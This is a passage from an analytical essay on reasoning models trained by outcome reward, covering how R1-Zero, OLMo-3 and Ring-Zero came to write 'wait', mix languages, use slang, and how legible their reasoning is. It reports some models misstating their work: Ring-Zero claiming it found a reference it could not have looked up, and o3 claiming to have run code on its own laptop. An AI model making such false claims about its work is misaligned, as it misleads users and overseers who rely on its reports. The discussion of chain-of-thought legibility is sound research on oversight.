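They suspect that the word was latent in the base model. Alibaba added extra reasoning and synthetic text in one stage of Qwen3's pre-training, but its report doesn't make clear whether this text contained reasoning traces. Two other runs support this suspicion. The same recipe applied to Qwen3-14B ended at 0.04 uses per thousand tokens, just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues' own run from Qwen3-4B reached 0.08 for a while, then fell back to 0.03. No run from a Qwen2.5 base reached 0.01.

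Outcome reward can therefore make a model regularly use a word that its base model almost never writes. Training can reinforce existing uses of the word, because at the base model's rate a run that samples 50 million tokens would contain it about 115 times.

### How OLMo-3 learned to write "wait"

After pre-training, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 0.04 times per thousand tokens. After mid-training, the rate was 4.03, and the word nearly always appeared at the start of a sentence. The increase came from less than 2% of the model's training text.

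The likely cause is the reasoning traces in the published list of training data. These traces made up about 8% of the mid-training text, and Ettinger and colleagues included them to prepare the model for later reasoning training. Some came from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ and some from Google's Gemini. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write traces for exercises meant to teach specific skills, including backtracking.

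The timing alone doesn't prove that the traces were responsible, because mid-training also added code, mathematics and examples of following instructions. Repeating the stage without the traces and counting "wait" again would show whether they were. Ettinger and colleagues ran a related experiment, applying zero-RL to two early versions of the base model that had seen different reasoning data. The version with too little reasoning data did not start giving longer answers, or learn to backtrack or verify its answers. They published only the curves for length and reward, not counts of these behaviors. Still, the result suggests that models learn some of their checking behavior, as well as the word "wait", from reasoning text.

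OLMo-3 learned to write "wait" largely from other models, some of which had already been through reinforcement learning to reason, so it would be a mistake to treat the word as a human habit that survived training. OLMo-3 may be imitating QwQ when it uses it. V3-Base is a cleaner case in this respect because its training text predates o1.

### What reward does to a word the model already has

Zero-RL raised OLMo-3's rate of reflective wording from about 5 uses per thousand tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, after which it fell to 12.7. The rate for MiMo, a Xiaomi model whose pre-training text also contained reasoning data, rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

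The prompt for OLMo-3's training told the model to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on the last line. It didn't mention a "User" or an "Assistant", or describe any other character. So a reflective word can become more common without a prompt that describes a thinking Assistant, like the one DeepSeek wrote for R1-Zero. This isn't a perfect control, because OLMo-3 had seen many chatbot-style examples during mid-training.

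Training increased OLMo-3's use of "wait" more on easy problems than on hard ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the word rose from 4.62 to 17.10 uses per thousand tokens, while on the much harder AIME 2024 it rose only from 5.03 to 7.37. If training only filtered out the base model's wrong answers, the frequency should have changed least on easy problems, where there are few wrong answers to remove. A habit learned on harder problems could spread to easier ones under either reading of R1-Zero.

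The trained model also used "wait" differently. The base model wrote it as "Wait," with a capital and a comma 89% of the time, and the trained model did so 38% of the time. Sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem, the base model wrote "Wait, that can't be right." The trained model used the word 36 times in its solution to the same problem, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already correct. Repetitions like "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses, and R1-Zero's aha moment contains a similar repetition, "Wait, wait. Wait."

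These clipped sentences might be an early step towards the compressed private language we would expect if the model were an optimizer without a character. But an efficient problem-solver doesn't need to write "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which sounds more like a nervous student. I don't think the change of form is much evidence for either reading.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make the word more frequent, even when the base model already uses it. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, and the word's rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. By the same step, it had risen to 1.58 times in the run that Ettinger and colleagues released. When Kou and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, as DeepSeek did, the rate hardly changed, and the result was inconclusive by the rule they had set beforehand. Nobody has identified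 which difference between the training recipes explains the different results. Even an exact count of "wait" in V3-Base would therefore not have been enough to predict the rise in R1-Zero.

Reinforcement learning also changes how often the word appears less when it follows fine-tuning. OLMo-3 Think learned from reasoning traces and preference data before its reinforcement learning, which raised the word's rate only from 3.9 to 4.5.

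### The injected-error test

When a model writes "wait" more than twice as often as before, the word might have become a verbal tic. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving OLMo-3 two versions of an unfinished solution, one correct so far and one with an arithmetic error they had inserted. They recorded whether the model wrote a reflective marker in the first two sentences of each continuation. They counted a marker after the error as a *hit* and a marker after the correct version as a *false alarm*.

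The base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct versions. After zero-RL the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. Kou and colleagues summarize such pairs with two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ converts a rate to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, so $z(50\%) = 0$. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how well "wait" separates errors from correct steps. The *criterion*, $c$, is high when the model rarely writes the word. For the base model, $z(H)$ is −0.07 and $z(F)$ is −0.85, so $d'$ is about 0.77 and $c$ is 0.46. After training, $d'$ is 1.29 and $c$ is 0.01, so the model's use of "wait" separates errors from correct steps better, and the model is also more likely to write the word in general.

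Before the experiment, Kou and colleagues had predicted that false alarms would rise while sensitivity stayed flat. They reasoned from historical linguistics, where a word that people use more and more tends to lose its meaning, as "going to" lost its sense of motion when it came to mark the future. The failed prediction makes the finding more credible, because they were not looking for it.

A single "Wait" is still weak evidence of an error. If one step in ten contained an error, 21% of the base model's uses of the word would follow an error, compared with 24% of the trained model's.

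The pattern is roughly what conditioning the base model on correct answers would produce. After an error, an answer that reconsiders is much more likely to end up correct, so selecting for correct answers should greatly increase reconsideration after errors (hits). It should barely increase reconsideration after correct steps (false alarms), where reconsidering changes little. In the experiment, hits rose by 27 points and false alarms by 5. An optimizer without a character that had learned to catch errors would show the same pattern, so the test is evidence against the wording being a meaningless verbal habit but doesn't favor either reading.

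The test is limited because it used only arithmetic errors, the experimenters rather than the model made those errors, and the results come from a single training run. In OLMo-3 models that had learned from traces first, reinforcement learning raised sensitivity slightly in the smaller model, from 0.82 to 1.02, and lowered it slightly in the larger one, from 0.97 to 0.86.

It is also unclear whether writing "wait" causes the model to recheck or only signals a recheck that was already coming. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps, and a judge model detected that the trained OLMo-3 then revised the step 20.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% after the neutral "Next,". The base model's rates were 11.7% and 5.0%. But a human check showed that the judge missed almost three quarters of the revisions, and Kou and colleagues treat the experiment as inconclusive. The word's appearance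 is probably not random, since Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found that a model's internal features just before "wait" affect whether it restarts, double-checks or expresses doubt.

### Checking without the word, and the word without checking

Zeng and colleagues saw checking grow from almost nothing in Mistral-Small-24B, but the model did not learn to write "wait". In one example, the trained model substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. Kou and colleagues sampled the same trained model and found "wait" seven times in 1.5 million tokens. The few real uses were all "But wait!" after the model had given its final answer.

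The two teams used different problems, and Zeng and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to identify the behaviors, a method that can give badly wrong results. In Kou and colleagues' check of OLMo-3, human annotators found that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences during zero-RL, while a small judge model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. The judge model's main error was labeling sentences from the base model as revisions when they weren't. GPT-4o found almost no revisions in the output of Mistral's base model, so the same error can't explain the rise that Zeng and colleagues report.

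Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which "Wait," served only to open a sentence, and the model began to write it 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not occur in three million tokens.

"Wait," all but disappeared even when Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. At the lower limit, almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers ran out of space and earned no reward, so training favored short answers, which could have explained the loss. When they planted "Next," instead, about 12% of it survived. My guess is that training discarded most of the planted style because it made the answers worse, and that "Wait," disappeared more completely because it sometimes set off pointless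 rechecking.

That fits the prediction that an optimizer keeps reflective words only where they help. But 512 examples are too few to give a model much more than a verbal habit, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a persona learned from trillions of tokens would survive reinforcement learning.

### R1-Zero among these models

None of the 120 models is V3-Base or R1-Zero. The DeepSeek models in the study are smaller ones trained on R1's answers, and the largest zero-RL model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as V3-Base. Kou and colleagues say they did not test reinforcement learning at the largest scale.

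Liu and colleagues' examples show that V3-Base sometimes wrote "wait" before any reinforcement learning, but not whether it did so more than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. They sampled 4,000 answers of roughly 200 tokens each, or about 800,000 tokens. At a rate of 0.05 per thousand, the model would have written "wait" about 40 times, so the few examples they printed are compatible with a rate well above or below that.

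If V3-Base was above the threshold, R1-Zero belongs with OLMo-3 and MiMo, where reward made a word the model already used more frequent. If it was below, R1-Zero resembles General-Reasoner's Qwen3-4B and would be a second, larger exception. I lean towards the latter case, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports that "wait" was nearly absent early in training. V3-Base is public, so anyone with enough hardware could check by running it on MATH-500 and counting how often it uses the word.

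The 17 runs in which "wait" stayed rare are also weaker evidence about R1-Zero than they seem. Kou and colleagues' own runs lasted 400 steps, and R1-Zero hardly used the word before step 4,000. If DeepSeek had stopped at step 400, R1-Zero would probably have looked like another zero-RL model that didn't use it. Steps in different projects aren't directly comparable, but "wait" might have begun to appear in some of the 17 runs if they had lasted ten or twenty times as long.

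Repeating R1-Zero's training on a current base model would no longer show whether reflective wording comes from reinforcement learning. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already write "wait", between 0.93 and 1.96 times per thousand tokens. Reports of emergent reflection therefore need to include the base model's rate. The report on the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero does not include it.

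Even if V3-Base used "wait" regularly, that would not show where R1-Zero's checking came from. V3-Base might have written "wait" mostly as people do in conversation, and reinforcement learning might then have attached a much better checking procedure to it. The injected-error results from OLMo-3 make this plausible, because in that model the word became a more reliable sign of errors as its use increased.

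A full history of the word "wait" and of the error checking would still not show whether R1-Zero has goals that belong to no character, because a simulated mathematician and a routine that simulates nobody could both write "wait" after finding an error. OLMo-3 is the best model for looking for a difference, because its versions before and after zero-RL are public. Researchers could test whether changing one of its persona features also changes how well it catches errors.

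## Language mixing, readability and human tone in the reasoning text

DeepSeek found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read and noticed that it sometimes switched between Chinese and English. Ring-Zero, a larger model that also began with zero-RL, used slang and praised its own ideas. Unreadable text might be a sign that reward had begun to strip away human conventions, though a model that used slang might still have been imitating people.

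### Mixing Chinese and English

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero occasionally mixed Chinese and English in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes this to V3-Base's training text, which was mostly in those two languages, and to R1-Zero's reward, which did not favor keeping to one language.

The "aha moment" excerpt is entirely in English, but Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, give examples of mixing from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model. In one, a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero ends with the English word "undefined". In another, an English sentence refers to "相似 triangles" ("similar triangles"). The model also wrote "wait a minute" in English, then wrote in Chinese that it needed to double-check its conclusion. When it got stuck, it sometimes switched to English altogether, often without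 reaching the right answer.

The short switches resemble those bilingual people make. "Undefined" also takes one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two each. A bilingual mathematician could follow all of these sentences, so this kind of mixing is not a private language.

Li and colleagues measured how often ten models mixed languages on the MATH-500 problems, which they gave in both English and Chinese. Their program removed formulas and then looked for changes between Chinese characters and English words. Most of the mixing happened on the Chinese versions:

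| Model | Training | Chinese problems with mixing | Switches per Chinese problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Base model | 32.2% | 9.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat model | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Zero-RL | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and outcome reward | 27.1% | 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome reward | 77.4% | 7.22 |

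Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable answers triggers language mixing. R1-Zero fits this conclusion poorly, although it is the only reward-trained model in the study known to have had no supervised fine-tuning. It mixed languages less than its base model, and about as rarely as DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from chat examples. Its mixed answers contained about two switches each, compared with sixteen for R1, and it never switched on the English problems.

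These figures probably understate how much R1-Zero mixed languages during training. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and they suggest this is one reason their result differs from DeepSeek's. Suppose the model has a 0.1% chance of switching language at each of 1,000 points in an answer. With greedy decoding it would never switch, but with ordinary sampling, which DeepSeek used in training, it would switch at least once in 63% of answers.

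The base model's figure is also unreliable. V3-Base often failed to stop and rambled about irrelevant things, so Li and colleagues left it out of their interpretation. But the rambling may explain the drop from 32.2% to 10.9% without the model having gained a new character or a new way of solving problems. A rambling answer is less likely to end with the right number in the right place, so selecting for correct answers would remove much of the rambling and any language switches in it.

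### The reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek added a language consistency reward when it trained R1:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 50 words in the wrong language scores 0.95 for language consistency. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

GRPO can magnify the difference between a language reward of 0.95 and one of 1, though it is small next to the whole point for a correct answer. If all 16 answers to an easy question are correct and only one contains a foreign word, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of −3.87, however small the gap in reward. A wrong answer among fifteen correct ones would get the same advantage. The language reward can therefore have a strong effect on questions a model has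 already mastered, while correctness still dominates on harder ones.

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on reasoning examples like R1's. During reinforcement learning, the model's language consistency got steadily worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy was about the same either way on mathematics, but slightly lower with the reward on programming.

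The decline is good evidence that outcome reward alone can weaken a human convention, even in a model that had learned it from examples. It doesn't show that breaking the convention was useful. Li and colleagues cite the loss of performance as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning, but performance barely fell in mathematics, the subject they study. The small loss in programming could also have come from training the model towards two goals at once.

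DeepSeek removed language mixing from R1's training examples too. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept only the correct ones in a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more, using their versions as a guide. DeepSeek also instructed DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. R1's friendly first-person voice is therefore poor evidence about R1-Zero. DeepSeek warns that these "vivid reasoning patterns" mainly reflect its own engineering.

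DeepSeek gives few details about what made R1-Zero's output hard to read, but the problems may have resembled those it later filtered out while training R1. Before R1's second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek found some of the model's output "chaotic and difficult to read", and discarded chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. If so, they are weak evidence that R1-Zero reasoned in an alien form, since a tired person's notes might have the same faults.

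### Whether mixing improves accuracy

Reward should favor mixing languages over the human habit of writing in one language if mixing makes answers more accurate. If it doesn't, mixing may still spread because nothing prevents it.

Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking every English word while the model answered Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell 5.6 percentage points from 90.6%, a statistically significant drop. On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the restriction improved accuracy.

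The exam result suggests that QwQ switched to English partly out of habit. It scored higher on these questions in Chinese (87.7%) than in English (84.3%), yet it still switched to English while solving the Chinese versions. A model that switched languages only to improve accuracy should have learned to stay in Chinese on these questions.

The drop on MATH-500 is also hard to interpret. Some of QwQ's cues for rechecking, such as "wait a minute", were in English, so blocking English may have removed useful checks along with the mixing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself could have hurt performance.

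Li and colleagues also tested language switches one at a time, by preventing a switch the model was about to make or forcing one it wasn't. In 76% of the 2,670 cases on the exam questions, switching made no difference to whether the final answer was correct. It helped in 14% and hurt in 10%. They then trained a small network to predict which switches would help and used it to guide the model. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the exam questions, though the gains varied a lot between random splits of the data.

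In another of their experiments, the share of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% by step 1,800 of reinforcement learning. At the start, mixed answers scored 0.438 on average and single-language answers 0.281, so GRPO would tend to reinforce mixing. By step 1,200, single-language answers scored slightly higher, but probably only nine answers were in one language at that step, since all the published percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 answers per checkpoint. The model had already been trained on R1's answers, so it is not a zero-RL model.

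Even a reliable gap in scores wouldn't show that mixing languages caused the correct answers, because training reinforces anything that tends to occur in them, whether or not it helps produce them, as with "wait". *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) studied prompts in many languages and found that switching languages more often had no significant effect on accuracy.

That study also found that models often don't switch languages the way people do. They reasoned mainly in English about questions in most languages, regardless of language family or script. This looks more like falling back on the language they handle best than imitating bilingual speakers. DeepSeek reports something similar in R1, which may reason in English about a question in a language other than English or Chinese. A model could do this without having a character or being a new goal-directed system.

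### What outsiders found when they ran R1-Zero

ARC Prize had less trouble with R1-Zero's output than DeepSeek's description would suggest. Its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports both models' results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. R1-Zero solved 14% and R1 solved 15.8%. R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, nearly twice as many as R1, but ARC Prize found "little to no evidence of incoherence" in its output.

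ARC Prize concludes that fine-tuning on human examples isn't necessary for accurate, legible reasoning where a program can check the answers. It also suggests that R1-Zero's training can create an internal language made of ordinary tokens. Its observations support the first conclusion much better than the second. A private language could use familiar words in unfamiliar senses, but then a reader should find at least some of the reasoning incoherent. ARC Prize doesn't count unclear passages, so its report is an informed impression.

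The readability of a model's reasoning can also depend on which company hosts the model. A researcher writing as Jozdien had reported that R1 often produced illegible chains of thought. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran the experiment through a different hosting company. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions with three answers each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was.

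With the original host, the average illegibility score was 4.3, and about 20% of answers scored 7 or more. With the new host, the average was 2.3 and no answer scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. The original host was more likely running the model badly, because if the gibberish had been an efficient private code, the host that produced more of it should not have done worse. Jozdien found the rerun convincing, but pointed out that illegible reasoning might still help a model more than no reasoning.

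The rerun covered only R1, but the same problem could affect reports about R1-Zero. ARC Prize noted that hardly any companies hosted R1-Zero, so a single faulty installation could have shaped many people's impression of it. Li and colleagues also used DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, so part of the difference they found between R1 and R1-Zero could come from the hosts.

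There is some evidence that better reasoning can be harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied 90,000 reasoning traces from 12 models and found that the best performers' traces were among the least legible. One would expect this if reward gradually traded readability for accuracy. But experts' working notes are also hard for beginners to follow, so poor legibility alone doesn't show that a model's reasoning is unlike a human's.

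OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, wrote much stranger text than anything DeepSeek has described in R1-Zero. A comment on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3's reasoning. The commenter doubts that o3 wrote this way for efficiency, since an efficient code wouldn't repeat a word for no reason. On this view, the wording drifted because nothing in the training rewarded a human style. The same drift could happen in a model that began by imitating people, so even text this odd would not show that the model had acquired goals of its own.

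### How Ring-Zero was trained

The most human-sounding reasoning comes from a larger model than R1-Zero. Researchers at Ant Group and three Chinese universities described it in *Ring-Zero* in July 2026. They started from Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, and ran some comparisons on a related base model with 104 billion.

The first stage closely resembled R1-Zero's training. The model wrote 16 answers per question and earned rewards for accuracy and format. The researchers set the KL penalty to a tenth of DeepSeek's, replaced the reference model every 400 steps, and gradually raised the length limit from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. At the end of this stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%.

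By then the reasoning had become very long, with redundant steps and circular arguments. The researchers took the shortest correct answer to each question and had the model remove anything it judged redundant. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these edited answers, a step they call self-distillation. Two more stages of reinforcement learning followed, and the last taught the model to work within different length limits.

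The finished model is therefore no longer a pure zero-RL model. All its fine-tuning examples came from its own earlier version, so no human demonstrated a style for it to copy, but the selection favored short, tidy reasoning. In later stages the researchers also used another language model to check answers to harder questions. This judge received the whole response and the reference answer, so it may have slightly favored reasoning it could follow, which R1-Zero's automatic checker could not have done.

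### Slang, guesses and self-praise

*Ring-Zero* reports that the model frequently wrote as if it had emotions. It marked mistakes with "brain fart" or "shit", wrote that it would "wing it", and praised its own work with "genius" or "nailed it". One passage about abstract algebra begins with "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here."

These phrases fit the sharpened simulacrum well because they don't obviously help with the mathematics. In one solution, under the heading "Genius Idea", the model proposes to turn a 100-by-100 chessboard a single color by flipping the colors of one row and one column. This cannot work, because the squares outside that row and column would keep their checkerboard pattern. People sometimes call a bad idea genius, but the label would serve no purpose in a system that kept only useful wording.

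Marks and colleagues propose a test for such cases. Behavior that resembles the people or characters in the training text supports their persona model, and behavior very unlike any of them counts against it. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Its reasoning seemed to get worse when it panicked, so training is unlikely to have rewarded the panic for being useful. Ring-Zero's slang also supports the persona model by this test. Marks and colleagues concede that it is often hard to tell whether a behavior counts as evidence.

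Some of Ring-Zero's human-sounding remarks accompany behavior that the reward would favor anyway. In one example, the model is asked to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. After a long attempt, it mentions "the time I've invested" and makes an educated guess of 20. The correct count is 110, because each pair of the 11 grid points on the diagonal determines two triangles. But a wrong guess in the right format still earned one point, while an answer that ran out of space earned nothing.

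*Ring-Zero* calls this behavior "context anxiety" and describes it as strategic panic near the length limit. The reward is enough to explain the guess, but it explains the wording less well, especially where the model supports its guess by saying it found a reference to a similar problem. Nothing in the described training let it look anything up. Marks and colleagues report a similar case, in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A model that has learned from people's accounts of their work might well make either claim. A student short of time would also guess, so the triangle example fits both explanations.

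The researchers suggest that the slang came from forum discussions and other informal writing in the pre-training data. This is a plausible hypothesis, but they did not trace the phrases to particular documents. They also don't report how often the base model or the trained model used the slang, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning made it more common.

If Ling's training data contained reasoning traces from other models, as OLMo-3's did, Ring-Zero could have learned slang such as "brain fart" from those traces rather than directly from people.

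R1-Zero may have sounded quite different, since its usual "we" is closer to a textbook than to a forum. Ring-Zero shows that a human tone can appear in a very capable model after extensive outcome reward, but it doesn't establish what tone R1-Zero had.

### Was Ring-Zero easier to read?

The researchers also compared Ring-Zero's reasoning with that of four other models: GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. An AI judge read pairs of solutions to 90 AIME problems, in random order, and chose the more comprehensible one or declared a tie. The judge was told to consider whether the steps followed from each other, whether the solution justified each step, and whether it contained invented facts. It chose Ring-Zero's solution most often in all four comparisons.

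This makes it hard to argue that heavy use of outcome reward must lead to unreadable reasoning. But the researchers did not name the AI judge or check its verdicts against human readers' judgments. An AI judge may rate text as easy to follow when a person would not, or may favor a familiar layout.

Self-distillation is a bigger problem for the comparison. Before it, Ring-Zero's reasoning was long and circular, as R1-Zero's may also have been. Afterwards, Ring-Zero used an average of 6,368 tokens on problems that all five models solved, less than half as many as any of the others. In one published example, it used 3,301 tokens, while GLM-5.1 used 39,192 and made several false starts. The judge had instructions not to prefer shorter solutions for their own sake, but removing false starts also makes a solution clearer. A comparison using the model from the end of the first stage would better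 isolate the effect of reward.

The readable solutions also sound different from the slangy ones. Many have numbered steps with headings such as "Understanding the Problem", as chatbot answers often do. The researchers treat this structure as a strategy that the largest model discovered by itself, since they had needed a special reward to get it from the 104-billion-parameter model. The larger model could also have learned the layout from chatbot answers in its pre-training data. Either way, a model that writes both neat headings and "brain fart" is better described as a simulator with several voices, or as a problem-solver that has kept bits of many people's wording, than as a single human character.

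Other models could learn from Ring-Zero's reasoning, which is some evidence that it wasn't a private code. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's solutions, it scored 78.4, compared with 72.6 for the version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline. But Ring-Zero was much better at mathematics than R1, so its solutions could have been better teaching material without being clearer.

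### Garbled text after the answer

The 104-billion-parameter model produced the most obviously unreadable text in *Ring-Zero*. In one comparison, the researchers required only that the reasoning appear between "think" tags. The model's responses quickly grew longer while its reward stayed flat. The researchers found that the model gave its answer and then continued with endless garbled text.

They fixed this by also requiring tags around the answer and an end-of-text marker after the last tag. A response that didn't stop properly no longer earned credit, and the garbled endings disappeared.

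The model may have kept writing after its answer because the loose format gave it no reason to stop. Base models often fail to stop anyway, as V3-Base did in the tests by Li and colleagues, and GRPO then reinforces any nonsense at the end of a correct answer along with the rest. This explains the extra text better than the researchers' claim that the model exploited the format, because the reward did not rise and so the model apparently gained nothing. The text also could not have been hidden reasoning about the problem, because it came after the answer.

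The same update rule helped make reasoning longer than it needed to be. During the first stage, Ring-Zero's answers kept growing even on simple questions that it already solved on the first try. The researchers attribute this to a version of the objective that adds up the contributions of all tokens, which gives longer answers more total weight. Bloated or garbled text can therefore result from details of the training code, even if the model has no rambling persona and doesn't need the extra text to solve the problem.

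### How much tone and unreadable text should count

A human tone is only modest evidence for the sharpened simulacrum. Outcome reward doesn't depend on tone, so a new problem-solving system could develop inside the network while its wording stayed close to the base model's. If, for example, a human tone is 95% likely under the simulacrum reading and 70% likely under the optimizer reading, observing it raises the odds of the simulacrum by a factor of only about 1.4. Slang that accompanies bad ideas deserves somewhat more weight, because an optimizer under strong pressure should have dropped it.

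Unreadable text would be much stronger evidence for the optimizer reading if the model needed it to solve problems. Suppose such text had a 2% chance of appearing by the end of R1-Zero's training under the simulacrum reading and a 20% chance under the optimizer reading. Finding it would multiply the odds of the optimizer reading by 10, but not finding it would lower them by only about a fifth, since even under that reading it probably wouldn't have appeared yet. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why readable reasoning can't settle the dispute.

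None of the known oddities in R1-Zero's text meets that standard. People can read both of the languages it mixed, and nobody has shown that its messier passages helped it find answers. A direct test would stop R1-Zero partway through a problem, rewrite its reasoning in plain English with every mathematical step preserved, and let it continue. If it solved as many problems as before, the original wording was unnecessary. If it solved far fewer, a second rewrite in R1-Zero's own style would show whether the model had depended on something in the wording that readers missed or had only done worse because the style was unfamiliar.

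## Sampling comparisons of base and reward-trained models

R1-Zero solves contest problems on a single try far more often than V3-Base. The base model might find the same solutions in hundreds of tries. If so, reward mainly made solutions the base model could already produce more common, as the strict version of the sharpened simulacrum predicts. Researchers have made this comparison with many smaller models, and the base model usually catches up. This result is weaker evidence about personas than about abilities, because it shows which problems a model can solve, not how it solves them.

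### How pass@k works

Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its questions.

A model can gain at pass@1 and lose at pass@1000. Suppose a test has two questions, and training makes the model much better at question A and worse at question B:

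| | Success per try, A | Success per try, B | pass@1 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.01% | 45.0% | 54.8% |

The trained model is over four times as accurate on one try. But even with 1,000 tries it has less than a 10% chance of solving question B, which the base model almost always solves eventually.

Conditioning the base model on being correct would raise its success rate on every training question it can solve at all. Losses on these questions must therefore come from ways in which real training differs from conditioning, such as sampling noise and shared weights.

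Pass@k also counts lucky guesses as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get about 64% of the problems right within 1,024 tries. Base models tend to give more varied answers than trained models, which gives them more chances to be right by luck.

### Where the base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. For mathematics, it compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with zero-RL models that other teams had trained from them, using six test sets that ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. The paper also covered programming and problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned.

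The trained models did better with one try per question, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, single-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

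Lucky guesses probably explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school questions, which the base model solved less than 5% of the time. The model had produced at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 questions. The same check on AIME found valid reasoning in five of only six clear cases. The base model also overtook the reward-trained one in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

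They conclude that the trained model's reasoning ability "remains bounded by that of its base model". Part of their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the likeliest of the base model's own answers. But a few decisive tokens can be very unlikely without changing the average much. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

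One of their side experiments used a KL coefficient of 0.001, the same as DeepSeek's. Single-try accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. R1-Zero's weak KL penalty is therefore no reason to expect that the model kept all of V3-Base's rarer solutions.

### Which solutions become easier or harder to reach

A base model can in principle write any solution, because it gives every possible text some probability, however small. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a question as within a model's reach only if the model solves it at least once in a fixed number of tries. They compared the models question by question, using up to 16,384 tries.

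Their main example is ProRL, a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models that Nvidia trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. The second version and its starting model both solved the same 2,388 questions. The trained model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that solves a question about once in 5,000 tries may or may not solve it during a test. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real.

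Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. ProRL assigned these solutions a lower probability than the starting model did on questions that only the starting model solved, and a higher probability on questions that only ProRL solved. So training seems to have made whole approaches more or less likely, including approaches that other solvers also use.

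ProRL's starting model had learned from R1's answers, so ProRL is not a zero-RL model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner comparison on 120 AIME problems, using a model they trained directly from Qwen3-4B-Base. The table combines some results from both studies.

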